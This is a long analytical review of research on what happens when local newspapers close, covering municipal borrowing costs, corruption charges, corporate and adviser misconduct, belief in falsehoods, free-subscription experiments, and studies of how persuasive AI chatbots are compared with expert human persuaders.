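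Baker and Murphy calculate the extra interest state by state. For Colorado, they start with the $13.89 billion of bonds its governments sold in 2025. They attribute 31.5% of that, or $4.38 billion, to news deserts, because that is the share of Coloradans who live in what the report counts as a news desert. Bonds last 11 years on average, so multiplying by 11 gives the total debt outstanding, $48.2 billion. An extra 8.6 basis points of interest on that debt comes to $41.5 million a year. Adding up the states gives $1.1 billion a year.

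The 8.6 basis point figure is too high. It is a weighted average of 11 basis points for revenue bonds and 5 for general obligation bonds, but the published study found only about 2 for general obligation bonds, which was not clearly different from zero. Using the figure for all bonds together, 5.5 basis points, would cut the total to about $700 million.

The definition of a news desert matters more. Baker and Murphy count a county as a news desert if it has no newspaper in the Editor & Publisher yearbooks, the directory from which the 2020 study took its list of daily papers. They find about 2,000, compared with 238 in Medill's October 2026 count. Many of the 2,000 have a weekly paper. Others may be suburbs that a daily in the next county covers, which could help explain why 52% of Marylanders appear to live in a news desert.

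Most of these counties had no daily to lose during the years of the 2020 study. Gao and colleagues found 1,863 counties with no daily at any point between 1996 and 2015 and left them out of their analysis. They measured the effect of losing a newspaper, which Baker and Murphy apply mainly to places where nobody has measured any effect.

The data in the 2020 study allow a narrower estimate. The 204 counties that lost a daily issued 92,397 of the bonds in the sample, with an average size of $4.68 million. They total about $430 billion over 17 years, or $25 billion a year. Multiplying that $25 billion by 11 years and 5.5 basis points gives roughly $150 million a year in extra interest. The true figure could be a few times higher, since the sample leaves out closures after 2015 and bonds that investors rarely trade, but it is unlikely to be near $1.1 billion.

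Rebuild Local News uses its $1.1 billion estimate to argue that $900 million a year in subsidies, enough for 15,000 reporters, would more than pay for itself, with a return of 22%. Even if the estimate were right, the savings would arrive slowly. Interest on existing bonds is mostly fixed, so new reporters could lower it only on new borrowing, which is about one eleventh of the debt in the first year. It is also uncertain whether opening a newspaper reverses the effect of closing one. Among 42 counties that gained a daily, bond yields fell by one basis point, which is indistinguishable from zero, though the new papers were much smaller than those that had closed.

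The report acknowledges some of these weaknesses, including its reliance on a decade-old list of newspapers, and notes that it omits other costs of losing local news, such as corruption. Those costs could justify a subsidy by themselves, but the borrowing figure alone is not enough to justify one.

### Do more corruption charges mean more corruption?

*No News is Bad News*, by Matherly and Greenwood, compared federal corruption cases from 1996 to 2018 in court districts where a major daily newspaper had closed (65 papers in all) with cases in districts where none had. In the published version, closures led to 6.9% more charges, 6.8% more defendants and 7.4% more cases, according to George Mason University, where Greenwood teaches. The accepted manuscript has slightly lower figures of 6.8%, 6.0% and 7.3%.

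Counting charges seems an odd way to measure corruption, because prosecutors charge only the people they catch, and newspapers help to catch them. In Bell, a poor city of about 37,000 people near Los Angeles, the local paper closed in the late 1990s. By 2010 the city manager, Robert Rizzo, was earning $787,637 a year, up from $72,000 when the city hired him in 1993. Officials had approved the raises at public meetings. Prosecutors charged Rizzo and seven others only after the Los Angeles Times asked for the salary contracts. Ruben Vives, one of its reporters, said later that with a reporter in town "someone would have got wind of this earlier". Without the Times's reporting, a count of charges would have missed the corruption in Bell.

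If closures had only made corruption harder to detect, charges should have fallen. They rose, so Matherly and Greenwood infer that corruption itself increased, probably by more than the charges did. This inference could be wrong only if prosecutors became more active after newspapers closed. If prosecutors had become more aggressive in general, drug cases should have risen too, but the researchers found no such rise. Average sentences and fines did not change either, which suggests that prosecutors had not started pursuing less serious cases. Current and former federal prosecutors also told the researchers that corruption is always a priority and that most cases come from the FBI.

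The timing fits the inference less well. Charges were clearly higher from the second year after a closure and kept rising for several more years. But in about 1,400 cases whose documents the researchers examined, an average of nine years had passed between the first illegal act and the charge. If that is typical, few of the people charged in the second or third year can have started after the closure. They may have carried on longer or stolen more because they felt safer, or something else may have brought old schemes to light. The nine-year average may also be too high, since it is based on the earliest date anywhere in a charging document.

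The definition of corruption is also broad. Besides bribery and embezzlement, it includes fraud and "schemes to defraud", which people outside government also commit. The result held when the researchers used another published list of offences. They repeated the analysis in Brazil, where 65 daily newspapers closed between 2011 and 2021, and again found more cases after closures. That estimate was larger, at about 13%, but much less certain, and only just statistically significant by the loosest conventional standard.

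Matherly and Greenwood could not establish why corruption rose. They found no support for the idea that worse candidates ran for office, or that officials behaved worse because nobody was auditing them. They favour a third explanation, that corrupt officials thought they were less likely to be caught, but their evidence for it is limited.

Their finding that online news does not replace newspapers needs similar care. They found no significant change in corruption where nonprofit newsrooms, local news websites or Craigslist had opened. But for nonprofit newsrooms, the best estimate was a fall of 4% to 6%, nearly as large as the rise after a newspaper closed. The data were also consistent with no effect or a fall twice that size. Nonprofit newsrooms may well reduce corruption, but this study was too small to tell.

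### Companies and financial advisers

Companies have less reason than officials to fear the local paper, which may depend on their advertising. When a toxic chemical from a DuPont plant caused an environmental disaster, the local press played it down, apparently because DuPont was by far the area's largest employer. If that were typical, losing a newspaper would not change how companies behave.

In *When the local newspaper leaves town*, Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) found that corporate misconduct increased after a local paper closed. They followed the factories, shops and offices of 1,383 listed companies from 2000 to 2017, using a database of penalties from 44 federal agencies for offences such as pollution, unsafe workplaces and fraud. In the three years after a closure, violations at nearby sites rose by 1.1%, and the dollar value of penalties for all kinds of offence rose by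 15.2%. Rebuild Local News misreports the second figure as a rise in environmental violations.

Because the study follows individual sites, it can separate the effect of a closure from much of what was happening to the company or the state. Heese and colleagues found similar results when they compared only sites of the same company in the same year. The increase was concentrated in counties with a single newspaper, where a closure removes most of the coverage, and among large companies and those that the local media had covered most. A general decline in the area should have affected obscure companies too. The data include only offences that regulators caught, a limitation they share with data on corruption charges.

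Financial advisers are particularly useful to study because their individual disciplinary records are public. In *When Spotlights Fade*, Li, Peng and Zhang (2025) followed about 947,000 of them through 247 newspaper closures between 2011 and 2017. Misconduct here includes settling a client's complaint, losing a job over alleged wrongdoing, and criminal or regulatory sanctions. After a closure, local advisers were 19% more likely to commit misconduct than advisers elsewhere. The records contain only about five cases per hundred advisers over eleven years, so a 19% rise means roughly one more case per hundred.

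The increase was larger in counties with more elderly and minority residents and fewer educated residents. It also held when the researchers compared advisers with those in nearby, economically similar counties. To test whether regulators were simply detecting more misconduct, the researchers separated types of misconduct and counties by how likely detection was, and concluded that advisers were behaving worse.

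One reason misconduct increased is that advisers who committed it were less likely to leave their jobs afterwards if the local newspaper had closed. Firms may be more willing to keep an adviser whose clients won't read about the case. This is the most direct evidence in any of these studies for how deterrence works, because it shows that the penalty shrank and offences increased.

Some people quickly find other sources of information when a local newspaper closes. *Not with a bang, but with a whimper*, presented in July 2026, found that financial analysts forecast the performance of nearby companies less accurately after a closure, but only for the next two forecasts. Analysts are paid to find information and have other ways to get it, which a retired client choosing an adviser or a resident wondering about the county's contracts usually lacks.

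### When the notices left the newspapers

It is hard to tell from the studies so far which loss mattered, because a town whose newspaper closes loses its reporters, editorials, advertising and some jobs at once. A change in Florida law altered only one of these. Florida used to require local governments to announce hearings, budgets and zoning changes in a newspaper. Legislators voted in 2022 to let them use a county website instead, according to Mainstreet Daily News, a Florida outlet. Kimberlyn Munevar, Anya Nakhmurina and Delphine Samuels describe their study of the effects in ProMarket.

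Samuels reports in a summary of the work that local governments in counties with such a website moved many of their notices out of newspapers, particularly those on subjects that tend to bring residents to meetings. Newspaper notices of public hearings fell by 44%, but visits to the county websites did not measurably increase. The number of residents speaking at meetings fell by 14% to 18%, and commercial zoning permits rose by 28% to 35%. The researchers are independent academics, but these figures come from the National Newspaper Association, whose members earn money from printing notices and have lobbied to keep them.

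More permits do not necessarily indicate misconduct. Some of the extra building may have been worthwhile, and residents who object to every project can also do harm. Because the newspapers stayed open, the study isolates the effect of telling people about a decision in a place they will see. Putting the same information on a public website did not have the same effect, which matters for any proposal to replace newspapers by publishing official records online.

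### From misconduct to lies

These studies support the claim that newspapers deter some wrongdoing. Officials, companies and financial advisers are very different groups, but a local paper could embarrass all of them, and all three behaved worse once it was gone. Other explanations probably contribute. Lenders may charge more partly because they know less, and voters may choose worse officials when they are less informed. But voters' choices don't explain the worse conduct among advisers or the higher penalties companies paid, because neither group is elected.

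The people in these studies also had a lot to lose. Officials can go to prison, companies can be fined, and advisers depend on the trust of clients who live nearby. The studies are therefore better evidence about a local official who might forge a document than about an anonymous account that posts a fake recording of that official.

None of these studies measured what residents believed, how many false claims circulated or whether anyone was persuaded. Fraud usually involves lying, so some of the extra misconduct must have involved more lies, but mostly to clients, regulators or auditors. None of the studies involved AI either. The closures in the American studies happened before 2020, when forging a convincing recording or invoice still took some skill. The studies can show that a newspaper made wrongdoing riskier, but not whether losing one matters more now that forgery costs almost nothing.

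The studies' closest evidence of amplification comes from comparing well and badly governed states. Losing a newspaper raised borrowing costs about twice as much where the state government was probably weak, so the damage depended on what other protection remained. Cheap AI fabrication might similarly make closures more damaging.

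## Are people without a local newspaper more exposed to falsehoods, or more likely to believe them?

People who read a local newspaper might see fewer falsehoods, because they spend less time on worse sources, or believe fewer of those they see, because they have other information to compare them with. The evidence favours the second explanation. Americans without a local paper don't seem to visit more unreliable websites than other Americans do. But among people who follow partisan media, those without a local paper seem more likely to believe their own side's falsehoods.

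### What people read when there is no paper

The Cairo Citizen covered Cairo, Illinois, for 152 years before it closed. In Medill Local News Initiative's *All the News That's Missing in Cairo* (2024), residents describe turning to social media afterwards, though some call it unreliable and full of rumours. Many journalists and academics assumed from places like this that misinformation spreads when a newspaper closes, but for a long time nobody had tested this on a large scale.

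Greene, Pisharody and colleagues (2024), in *An evaluation of online information acquisition in US news deserts*, used browsing records from August and September 2021 for millions of Microsoft Edge users who had agreed to share diagnostic data. The records covered about a tenth of all desktop browsing in the United States. For each county, the researchers counted visits to low-quality sites, fake local news sites and national news sites per million web requests. They classed a site as low-quality if at least two of four published lists rated it a poor source, which gave more than 1,300 sites. They defined a news desert as a county with no local daily or weekly newspaper.

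In the median news desert, a county with no newspaper, 721 of every million requests went to low-quality sites. The median was 1,302 in counties with one newspaper and 1,461 in counties with two or more, so these sites took up less than 0.2% of browsing in the typical county of each kind. Of the ten counties that used these sites most, only one had no newspaper.

Because news deserts tend to be smaller and poorer than other counties, the researchers compared the two groups in three ways. The first made no adjustment. The second matched each news desert with counties that have a paper but are similar in population, income, education, broadband access, racial make-up and voting. Matching makes a difference in browsing less likely to come from any of these traits, but it can't account for traits that nobody measured. The third dropped the matching, adjusted for the same traits statistically,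 and compared counties only within the same state and on the same day.

| Extra views per million requests in news deserts | Low-quality sites | Fake local news sites | National news sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | −18 (48) | −0.09 (0.22) | +277 (373) |
| Matched counties | +24 (69) | −0.30 (0.31) | +331 (341) |
| Same state, same day | −19 (65) | −0.09 (0.14) | +973 (252) |

The number in brackets is the standard error, which measures how much the estimate could vary by chance. If an estimate is less than about twice its standard error, the true value could easily be zero. By that test, none of the three comparisons shows a clear difference between news deserts and other counties in their use of low-quality or fake local news sites. The estimates are also fairly precise. The matched comparison leaves the most room for extra views in news deserts, but even there the limit is about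 160 per million, roughly a tenth of the median in counties with two or more papers.

The median news desert had half the low-quality traffic of the best-served counties, but the averages hardly differed. A few news deserts must have had very high readings, which can easily happen in counties with few Edge users. The averages are the safer guide, and they support the conclusion that news deserts had no more low-quality traffic than the best-served counties, rather than half as much.

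People mostly reach unreliable sites through social media and search engines, so the researchers also compared those routes. Before adjustment, social media sent people in news deserts to low-quality sites slightly less often than people in other areas. After adjustment, there was no clear difference. For search engines, there was no clear difference in any comparison. Microsoft, which runs the search engine Bing, supported the study and employed two of its five authors.

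#### What the browsing records leave out

The study didn't follow people over time, so it can't show how their reading changed when a paper closed. One possible bias is that people who prefer unreliable sites were more willing to let their newspaper close. That would have raised traffic to those sites in news deserts, yet the study found no more of it there than elsewhere.

The sample is a more serious limitation. Desktop users are older than average, and the records include nothing that people read on a phone. They also cover only two months of a year without a national election. Since then, Facebook has made news less visible, according to *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025). Chatbots, which hardly anyone used in 2021, have also become a common way to look things up.

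The records also show only which site someone visited, so if a neighbour posts the false story about the county clerk in a Facebook group, Edge logs only a visit to Facebook. Greene and colleagues therefore have good evidence about websites that publish falsehoods for a national audience, but almost none about local rumour.

A survey by Northwestern's Medill school gives some idea of how many people get their news in places where rumours circulate. Qualtrics polled 1,000 people in July and August 2025, half in news deserts and half in counties with plenty of news. MediaPost's *Starved For News* reports that 51% of people in news deserts who followed the news daily relied on non-journalistic sources for it. About 42% used social media groups or pages every day and 30% used influencers, while 41% watched local television.

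Medill's summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *With no local news, those in news deserts turn to social media*, puts non-journalistic sources ahead of news organisations "by a small margin". With at most 500 respondents, the margin of error is at least four points, so the two are statistically level. MediaPost compares the two groups of counties on several other questions but not on this one, so it is hard to say how much of the 51% is due to the missing newspaper. People in well-served suburbs also use Facebook groups, and those groups are usually right when they report something like a burst water main.

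MediaPost reports that 46% of people in news deserts trusted local news, against 59% where it was plentiful, and that 9% had spoken to a journalist in the past five years, against 22%. These differences are suggestive, because someone who has never met a reporter has less reason to believe one over a neighbour.

In a comment under the article, Gordon Borrell of the research firm Borrell Associates objected that counts of news deserts overlook radio stations with real journalists. He pointed to the Rural Radio Network, which covers a dozen Nebraska counties on the list. A quarter of the survey's news desert residents used local radio or podcasts daily. If some news deserts have more reporting than the label implies, comparing them with other counties will understate the effect of having no reporting at all.

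### Who believes their own side's falsehoods

Li and Wagner (2026), in *Partisanship in Context*, studied belief in falsehoods among 2,063 people in 295 counties, matching counties that had a local newspaper with similar ones that had none. People who chose media on their own political side were more likely to believe falsehoods spread by their own party's leaders, and this pattern was stronger in counties without a local paper. The pattern appeared among supporters of both parties.

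This is the closest that research on newspapers comes to testing amplification without AI. Partisan media take the place of an AI campaign, and following them was associated with a larger increase in false belief in places without a newspaper.

The resemblance is limited because researchers can randomly assign people to hear from an AI system, but these people chose whether to watch partisan news. Those who already believed the falsehoods may have sought out channels that repeat them, and matching counties doesn't address that. There were also only about seven people per county. Li and Wagner's results held up under several checks for hidden differences, but they still show only a link between what people chose to watch and what they believed.

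Press coverage has made stronger claims. Dudley (2026) concludes in *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* that closures are pushing people "off a cliff". Brier Dudley edits the Seattle Times's Free Press Initiative, which exists to draw attention to newspapers' troubles. His column is more useful for its interview with Wagner, who attributes the result to what people turn to instead. They could replace local information with good national reporting, but "they're replacing it with more ideological national information". Wagner says much of that information is accurate, but a good deal is not, and it treats one side far more gently than the other.

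Wagner's explanation matters because the falsehoods in the study came from national politicians. A county weekly rarely checks what a president says about the economy, so it can't protect readers mainly by correcting such claims. Daily papers once carried national stories from agencies such as the Associated Press, which did some of that checking, but many chains have since cut the service to save money. Otherwise the benefit has to come from the other news people read. Someone who reads a paper that takes both parties seriously may be slower to assume that the party they oppose is lying.

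### The same dose with less to balance it

The two findings are compatible. Greene and colleagues point out that people in news deserts can read as much low-quality material as anyone else and still end up worse informed if they have no trusted paper to read alongside it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in each of two counties see the post about the county clerk. Of those who see only the post, 30% believe it, compared with 10% of those who have also read a newspaper's account of the bidding. In the county with a paper, 40 people have read that account, so 4 of them and 18 of the other 60 believe the post, for a total of 22. In the county without a paper, 30 people believe it, eight more than in the other county, although the same number saw it.

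A browsing study of these two counties would find no difference in exposure, because everyone saw the post, but a survey would find the gap in belief. Greene and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out this kind of harm, and suggest testing whether people in news deserts are worse at spotting false stories or more resistant to fact-checks.

The argument should be strongest for elections, since much of what people dispute about them is local. A reporter can watch a county count its ballots or find out why a machine jammed. In *Local News, Partisanship, and Perceptions About Election Administration* (2025), Abus, Bai and Dunaway argue that local news was traditionally voters' main source of such facts, and that as reporting capacity shrinks, voters may rely on their party to judge whether a result was honest. Supporters of the losing side usually trust a count less than supporters of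 the winner do. A newspaper might narrow that gap by giving both sides the same account of how the votes were counted.

### Fewer split tickets

If people without a local paper rely more on their party, that should show in how they vote. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018), in *Newspaper Closures Polarize Voting Behavior*, studied split-ticket voting, which here means voting for one party's candidate for president and the other's for the Senate. They identified 110 daily and weekly papers that closed between 2009 and 2012. In each county that had lost one of these papers and had a Senate race in 2012, they measured the gap between Barack Obama's share of the vote and the Democratic Senate candidate's. If Obama won 52% of a county's vote and the Senate candidate won 58%, the gap is six points. If everyone votes for the same party in both races, the gap is zero.

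Counties that lost a paper averaged about 415,000 residents of voting age, against 101,000 in other counties. Their typical household income was $57,268, against $46,779. A direct comparison would therefore have been mostly between large, prosperous counties and small, poorer ones. To make the two groups as alike as possible, the researchers used a computer search to decide how much weight to give each trait when matching counties. This left 66 counties with a closure and 77 without. The matched counties had an average of 433,000 residents of voting age and an income of $57,284, and were also close in age, race, education, broadband access, location and past partisanship. Each comparison stayed within one state, so that voters faced the same Senate candidates.

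The gap was 1.9 points smaller in the counties that had lost a paper, a result that would arise by chance about 4% of the time. Three races for the House of Representatives in 2018 were closer than that, according to the researchers' Scientific American article, *Why Losing Our Newspapers Is Breaking Our Politics*.

Darr and colleagues tested in two ways whether the closures caused the difference. First, they looked at the 2012 vote in 25 counties that lost a paper in 2013 or 2014. The closures couldn't have affected that vote, so any difference would have had another cause. The gap in these counties was 0.4 points larger than in matched counties, which is indistinguishable from zero. The group is small, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out a fall of 1.9 points. Second, they estimated how strongly a trait they had missed would need to affect closures to explain the result away.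 One that doubled the odds of a closure would be enough. That is a strong influence, since an additional broadband provider raised the chance of a closure by 13%, though a local advertising slump could plausibly be that strong.

The size of these counties also raises doubt. Most were probably large enough to keep another newspaper, and losing one paper among several seems a small change to produce a visible shift in votes. Gao and colleagues found that closures had no detectable effect on borrowing costs where at least four dailies had been publishing. Darr and colleagues argue, however, that a paper's mere presence among people's options matters, even if it covers little politics.

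Voters in these counties did not leave the Senate race blank more often, though some presumably would have if they had simply known less. The results followed party lines more closely, which suggests that voters used the party label in place of what they no longer knew. The researchers acknowledge that ignorance could also produce straight-ticket voting.

Party-line voting matters here because people who judge politics by party are the ones who accept their own party's falsehoods. Voting that way is not itself a false belief, and a voter can have excellent reasons for it. Some evidence suggests that a newspaper's content can make people less partisan. *Home Style Opinion* follows a California paper that replaced national politics on its opinion page with local writers and issues. Afterwards, politically engaged residents felt less distant from the other party than similar people in a comparable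 town whose paper had changed nothing. Because the paper stayed open, the difference must come from what it printed. But the study covers only one paper, and the effect was on engaged people, not everyone.

### Do they turn to national news or away from it?

Darr and colleagues assumed that people who lose a local paper switch to national news. Greene and colleagues found some support for this. News deserts had about 970 more views of national sites per million requests, roughly the difference between Philadelphia and New York, but only one of the three comparisons showed this clearly. Li and Wagner found instead that people without a local paper used less national mainstream media.

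Some of the conflict comes from definitions. Greene and colleagues counted the 25 most visited news sites as national. These include the New York Times and CBS, but also Fox News, HuffPost, the New York Post and the Daily Mail. The Daily Mail is also on their list of low-quality sites. Someone who switched from the New York Times to HuffPost would lower Li and Wagner's figure but not change Greene and colleagues'.

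Newspapers that stayed open but began to charge provide better evidence of what people do when they lose access. *Paywalls* (Ang, Moorthy and colleagues, 2026) dates the introduction of online subscriptions at 869 American dailies and uses 146 that had not introduced them by 2020 as a comparison. It combines this with browsing records from more than a million households between 2006 and 2020. Time spent on a paper's site fell by nearly 30% within a year of the paywall. The readers who left moved to the four big national newspapers. They did not move to local television or to community sites such as Nextdoor, and there was no measurable move to social media.

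This is a difference-in-differences design, with similar trends in the two groups before the paywalls, so it is stronger evidence of cause than either survey or snapshot. It does not quite settle the disagreement, because it covers paywalls rather than closures. The people shut out had been reading a newspaper's website until the month before, and such readers may well look for another newspaper. Li and Wagner's respondents include people who had gone without a local paper for years and never had the habit. Both studies link reduced access to local papers with a more left-leaning news diet. The displaced readers' news diets moved left because local papers' audiences lean to the right of national ones, and Li and Wagner found that lacking a local paper went with heavier use of liberal partisan media but not conservative.

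Ang and colleagues also used Gallup's daily surveys from 2008 to 2017 to measure what people knew about the economy. They compared respondents' views of whether local businesses were hiring or cutting staff with the actual growth of the county's economy. After the local paper put up a paywall, people were right less often about the local economy, but as often as before about the national one. The fall was concentrated in households earning less than $24,000 a year. These people had not been lied to, but they knew less about a subject that only the local paper covered, so they would have had less knowledge with which to judge a false claim about a local employer.

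People behind paywalls also felt safer, apparently because they read fewer crime stories. Since local papers report crime heavily, their former readers may have come to judge the risk more accurately. Newspapers also distort some beliefs, so losing one does not make every belief less accurate.

### What happens when people check for themselves

Someone who doubts a story and has no local newspaper to check will probably search for it online, as many media literacy courses recommend. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on whether searching helps people judge if a story is true.

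In the first, about 3,000 Americans read popular news articles within 48 hours of publication. The researchers told a random half to search online before judging whether each article was true, and asked six professional fact-checkers to judge the same articles. People told to search were 5.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true, an increase of 19%.

In the second experiment, people judged an article, searched, then judged it again. After searching, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false now called it true, while only 5.8% of those who had first called it true now called it false. A third experiment used the same articles three to six months later, when fact-checkers had had time to publish, and searching increased belief in the false ones by about as much. The increase was also about as large in a fourth experiment on Covid-19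 stories, a subject with plenty of reliable reporting.

In the fifth, participants installed a browser extension that recorded their Google results. Searching raised belief in false articles by 10.7 points overall, but the increase was concentrated among people whose results included unreliable sites. People who saw only highly reliable sites were no more likely to believe the false articles than people who hadn't searched. This comparison is weaker evidence than the rest, because the researchers did not control which results people got, and people who are easier to fool may also search badly.

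The wording of a search strongly affected its results. About 9% of searches were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that lockdowns and vaccine mandates were causing an "engineered famine". Searches that included "famine" but not "engineered" returned no unreliable sources, while 63% of searches with both words returned at least one, because only the people spreading the story used the phrase. Researchers use "data void" to describe a search term about which people have published only unreliable material.

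Searching also raised belief in true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment, and the gains were larger for true stories from obscure outlets. To some extent, finding a story repeated elsewhere makes people believe it, whether or not it is true. The effect of searching may also depend on the case. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for more information, and the already low credibility they gave the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9 on the researchers' scale.

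Aslett and colleagues did not test people in news deserts, but where the searcher lives should make little difference for a national story. That fits the finding that search engines sent people in news deserts to unreliable sites no more often than people elsewhere. Search results for a rumour about a county clerk, however, depend on whether a reporter has written about it, and the advice to look it up relies on someone having done so. If no one has, the results would be the original post and perhaps some copies. None of the experiments used a local rumour, so the claim that searching would make people believe one is an extrapolation.

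### Would people read the paper if they had one?

The balancing effect depends on how many people read the balancing article. In the two-county example, 40 of the 100 people who saw the false post had also read the newspaper's account. If only two had, the county with a newspaper would have 29.6 believers on average instead of 22, almost as many as the county without one.

In 2021, Dan Hopkins and Tori Gorton recruited 5,059 Pennsylvanians who subscribed to neither the Philadelphia Inquirer nor the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. They used postcards and Facebook advertisements to offer a random half, 2,529 people, 13 weeks of free online access to the paper serving their area. Only 44 people, or 1.7%, accepted. The offer had little or no effect on what people knew, how they took part in politics or what they thought (Hopkins and Gorton 2024, *Unsubscribed and undemanding*).

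They then paid to put a state news article, on subjects such as Covid-19 policy or the state's finances, into participants' Facebook feeds each Monday for several weeks. The articles received tens of thousands of views but again produced no significant change in political knowledge, according to Dolan (2024), in *Free newspaper subscriptions were offered to thousands. The results were stunningly bleak*.

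These people were politically engaged. In the 2018 midterm elections, 92% of them voted, compared with 51% of eligible adults in the state. More than 19% watched the Fox News hosts Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity, and 12% read the New York Times. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to accept the offer, and some Republicans said they refused because they thought the papers were biased. Hopkins and Gorton conclude that the engaged citizens who used to read local papers now prefer national, partisan news. If so, the people most exposed to political falsehoods are also among those least likely to read the local paper that might offset them.

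A second experiment had a similar result. During the 2022 midterm campaign, the political scientist Andrew Trexler worked with the News & Observer in Raleigh, North Carolina, to give about 500 voters in a neighbouring county a free two-month subscription. *Making Local News Free to Read Does Not Increase Readership* (University at Buffalo, 2026) reports that 19 of them, or 3.8%, ever logged in, seven of them only once. The newspaper also emailed them dozens of newsletters, and they opened more than half, though one in four asked to stop receiving them. At the end, they knew no more and trusted the media no more than people who had received nothing.

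Both experiments recruited only or mostly people who had already passed up the newspaper, and both offered a big-city title rather than a weekly that covers the reader's own school board. They show that making a paper free does not create readers, even though casual readers leave when a paper starts to charge. They do not show what happens to existing readers when their paper disappears, and the paywall research suggests that those readers do lose something.

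Some people value local news highly. Using a model of how people divide their time among news sources, Bang, L'Heude and Postlewaite estimate that losing the local newspaper costs people $923 on average, well above the price of a year's subscription in most places. The average can be that high even if many people wouldn't want the paper for free. In Ang and colleagues' records, fewer than 15% of households spent even ten minutes on their local newspaper's website in a year, which suggests that only a minority read it online. The records exclude print, which still had many readers for much of the period studied.

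A small readership weakens a newspaper's effect on what people believe much more than its effect on how they behave. A clerk thinking of forging an invoice has to worry about the paper if the county prosecutor reads it, even if few others do. Her neighbours will be better informed only if they read it or hear about it from someone who did.

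## How persuasive is AI, and does accuracy matter to its effect?

Whether losing a newspaper makes AI more harmful depends partly on how much AI can change people's minds and whether it needs falsehoods to do so. In experiments with paid volunteers, AI persuaded people more effectively than expert humans did, and listeners could barely tell its accurate claims from its inaccurate ones.

### AI against expert humans

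*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten proposals for British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically 14 minutes long, with an AI system or a person trying to change their mind, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. The persuasive effect is the difference in average agreement between the two groups afterwards.

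AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, shifted agreement by about 13 points. Every group of humans did worse.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasive effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Online workers chosen at random (132) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament (87) | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers (19) | 6.9 | 5.9 |
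| Elite debaters (56) | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament had 1,154 entrants and four elimination rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Even the most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, four below AI's.

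The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. These debaters made about 50% more claims than before, but their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could be chance. The AI's effect was still 4.1 points larger.

Limiting the length and speed of AI's replies worked better. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

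In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity gave about 7 pence more. AI can therefore change what people do as well as what they say they think, at least when little is at stake. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, also found that AI raised the share of people signing a real petition by 19.7 points, but its effects on attitudes did not correlate with its effects on behaviour.

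AI has done less well against humans when an audience judged both sides. In *This House Debates AI* (2026), five raters scored each Oxford-style debate between a language model and human experts. The model won 51.2% of its debates, ranked sixth of 21 debaters and was about as convincing as its opponents. The presence of an opponent may not explain the difference, because the raters were judging a contest rather than making up their own minds in a private chat.

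### The number of claims

AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can fit into a conversation. AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation without limits, compared with about 12 when the researchers held it to human speed and length. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasiveness between AI and people.

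The participants' ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by about half as much.

The experiments don't show why extra claims persuade. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. People might also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without examining any of them. That would be the most worrying explanation, because those listeners would be unlikely to spot a falsehood.

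An earlier set of experiments reached a similar conclusion by changing AI's instructions. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling or appeals to moral values. The most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, which moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the listener added less than half a point. A false story that AI tailors to each resident of a county may therefore be little more persuasive than one version for everybody.

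Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, give reason to doubt how general the mechanism is. They tested seven leading models from 2025 on 19,145 people and two American issues, the minimum wage and whether state colleges should charge immigrants without legal status the lower tuition that residents pay. On tuition, a conversation with AI raised support for the policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a real campaign advertisement. On the minimum wage, AI's effect was 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for an advertisement in an earlier experiment. These figures are changes in the share of people who ended up on the chatbot's side, so they are not comparable with average shifts on a 0 to 100 scale.

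In the second of the two experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive model at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. Instructing the models to use facts and evidence did not make them more persuasive overall. It seemed to help Claude and Grok, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with the instruction and 20.4 without it. Conversations that cited more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those that urged people to do something, such as calling a state representative, were more persuasive.

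Chen and colleagues rated how prominent evidence was in each conversation instead of counting claims, and GPT-5 may have made many claims under either instruction. Their findings on strategy are also only correlations. Still, providing a lot of information is probably not the only way AI can persuade, and the instruction that works best for one model can work poorly for another.

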